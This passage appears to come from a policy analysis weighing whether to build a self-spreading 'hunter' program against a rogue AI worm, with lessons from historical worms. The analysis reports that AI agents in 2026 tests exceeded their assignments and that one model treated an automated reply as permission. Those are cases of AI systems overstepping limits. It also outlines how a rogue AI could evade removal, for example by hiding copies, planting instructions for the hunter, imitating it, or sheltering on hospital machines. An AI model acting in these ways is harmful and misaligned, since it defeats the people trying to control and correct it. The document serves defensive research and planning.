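**Recognising the target.** Welchia looked for Blaster by name and missed two variants that were already circulating. A hunter could do better by studying each machine before acting, as Guan and colleagues' worm did, but a rogue AI may leave nothing distinctive to find. The 2026 worm ran on an unmodified public model, so finding that model on a computer would not show that the computer was infected, and a hunter that deleted every copy would destroy the work of people who had installed it themselves. The hunter would have to judge by behaviour, and a rogue AI that copies files and logs in to other machines can look much like an administrator's automated tools. The police avoided most of this difficulty by capturing a channel that only infected machines contacted.

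Vermeer notes that digital vermin could work only if the rogue AI had not secured its machines against them. This condition is secondary infectivity, which also decided the outcome in the models of competing worms. Speed may matter less than it did against Blaster, because the 2026 worm took about five days to reach half of a small network. It had to query its language model hundreds of times for each target. A hunter could keep up without flooding networks as Welchia did. But the slow spread also gives owners and internet providers time to act, which weakens the case for a hunter that spreads by itself. Guan and colleagues expect such worms to spread faster as models and chips improve.

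**Expiry.** Welchia was built to delete itself after a set date, which removed it from computers that nobody had cleaned. This worked partly because Welchia could not rewrite itself. A hunter that can rewrite itself could remove its own expiry date, so the limit would have to be outside its code. Its operator could run the hunter's model only in the operator's own data centres, so that copies elsewhere could do nothing once the operator cut the connection. Silex stopped in a similar way when its author shut down the control server. But a rogue AI could also stop the hunter by cutting the same connection.

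Signed updates let Hajime's author change almost every copy within about a day, and they would let a hunter's operator correct mistakes just as quickly. But anybody who stole the signing key, including the rogue AI, would gain the same power. A signature also proves only who sent an order, and doesn't make an agent follow it sensibly. GPT-6 Astra treated an automated reply as permission, which shows that an agent can misjudge authority even when nobody has forged anything.

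**Closing the original weakness.** Guan and colleagues warn that surviving copies of an AI-driven worm can break into cleaned machines again, so leaving the original weakness open, as most of the FBI's operations did, would be a serious mistake. A patch would not be enough, since the worm used bad settings and stolen or default passwords as well as software flaws. A hunter would have to change a stranger's settings and passwords, which could lock out the owner. These changes would differ from machine to machine, unlike the small, uniform changes in most of the authorised operations.

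### An opponent that can respond

Blaster was easy for Welchia to remove because it did not patch the vulnerability it had used to get in or detect that another program was deleting it. In the equations for competing worms, the hostile worm likewise never changes its behaviour.

A rogue AI might resist removal in ways that Blaster could not. It could hide copies of itself, or leave a few obvious ones for the hunter to find. It could plant instructions in files that the hunter would read, or imitate the hunter so that owners blocked both. It could also move to machines that people are afraid to switch off, such as those in hospitals or power stations, where a mistaken repair would be most dangerous. No published experiment has set a hunter against an AI that resists in these ways. The closest earlier case is Hajime's contest with Mirai, in which the two worms mostly competed to reach devices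 first.

Because of this difference, the successes of the earlier cases carry over to a hunter less well than the harms. The harm to owners and networks should carry over, because it came from repairers entering machines they did not understand. But Retadup and Emotet could not resist an uninstall command, and their operators lost control of the servers before they could respond.

### The best case for preparing a hunter

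An emergency is a bad time to write such a program. Welchia appeared a week after Blaster, and both its patching and its scanning were faulty. If an AI spread beyond the reach of owners and internet providers, a government would be under pressure to release a program of this kind, and the players in all four RAND exercises wanted to release one.

Preparing a hunter in advance would leave time to test it on isolated networks, decide who could order its release and tell other governments how to recognise it. RAND's players wanted a private channel to China about rogue AI before a crisis, because they thought setting one up during one would be too slow. The hunter's operators could also start with networks whose owners had agreed. Some of this work would be useful even if nobody released the hunter. Smith and colleagues report that players wanted to capture and quickly analyse copies of a rogue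 AI, which ordinary responders would also need to do.

In an extreme case, a government might reasonably choose a flawed hunter over Vermeer's other two options, which would damage the systems that people need to survive the crisis.

### The best case against

The hunter would be an AI that breaks into computers around the world, copies itself and acts without waiting for people. If it went wrong, it would become a second rogue AI. That risk is more than theoretical, because agents in the 2026 tests went outside much narrower assignments. An attacker could also steal the program or adapt it, as Silex's author probably did with part of BrickerBot.

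A hunter that enters through vulnerabilities would also give its operator a reason to keep some of them secret, even though telling the manufacturer would be safest. The rogue AI could exploit those vulnerabilities too.

Ordinary defence does not have these drawbacks. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues for protecting the systems an AI would attack, since the same protection would hold against a hostile state or a criminal using AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that comes close to a programme for this. The Centre tells organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, make sure they can isolate and recover infected systems, and take offline any old equipment they cannot patch or monitor. Neglected home devices would remain. The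 proposal to let neighbouring machines patch one another would at least reach those devices before the AI did, though it has the same problem of consent.

The notification experiments showed that efforts to harden computers often fail to reach everybody, so hardening cannot replace a response to an AI that is already loose. But a hunter would be useful only if the AI were too widespread for owners, providers and police to remove, yet weak enough for a hunter under human control to beat. Vermeer's doubts about the second condition, and the evidence that agents exceed their assigned limits, suggest that very few cases may meet both conditions. This is a stronger objection to releasing a self-spreading hunter than to research on one.

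Such research could begin with a fairly simple experiment on the test network that Guan and colleagues plan to publish. They will share the worm itself only with researchers they have vetted. A vetted team could release the worm on this network with and without a hunter, add ordinary machines that the hunter has no permission to touch, and count the infections it removes and the machines it breaks or enters without permission. The team could then repeat the trial with a worm instructed to resist.
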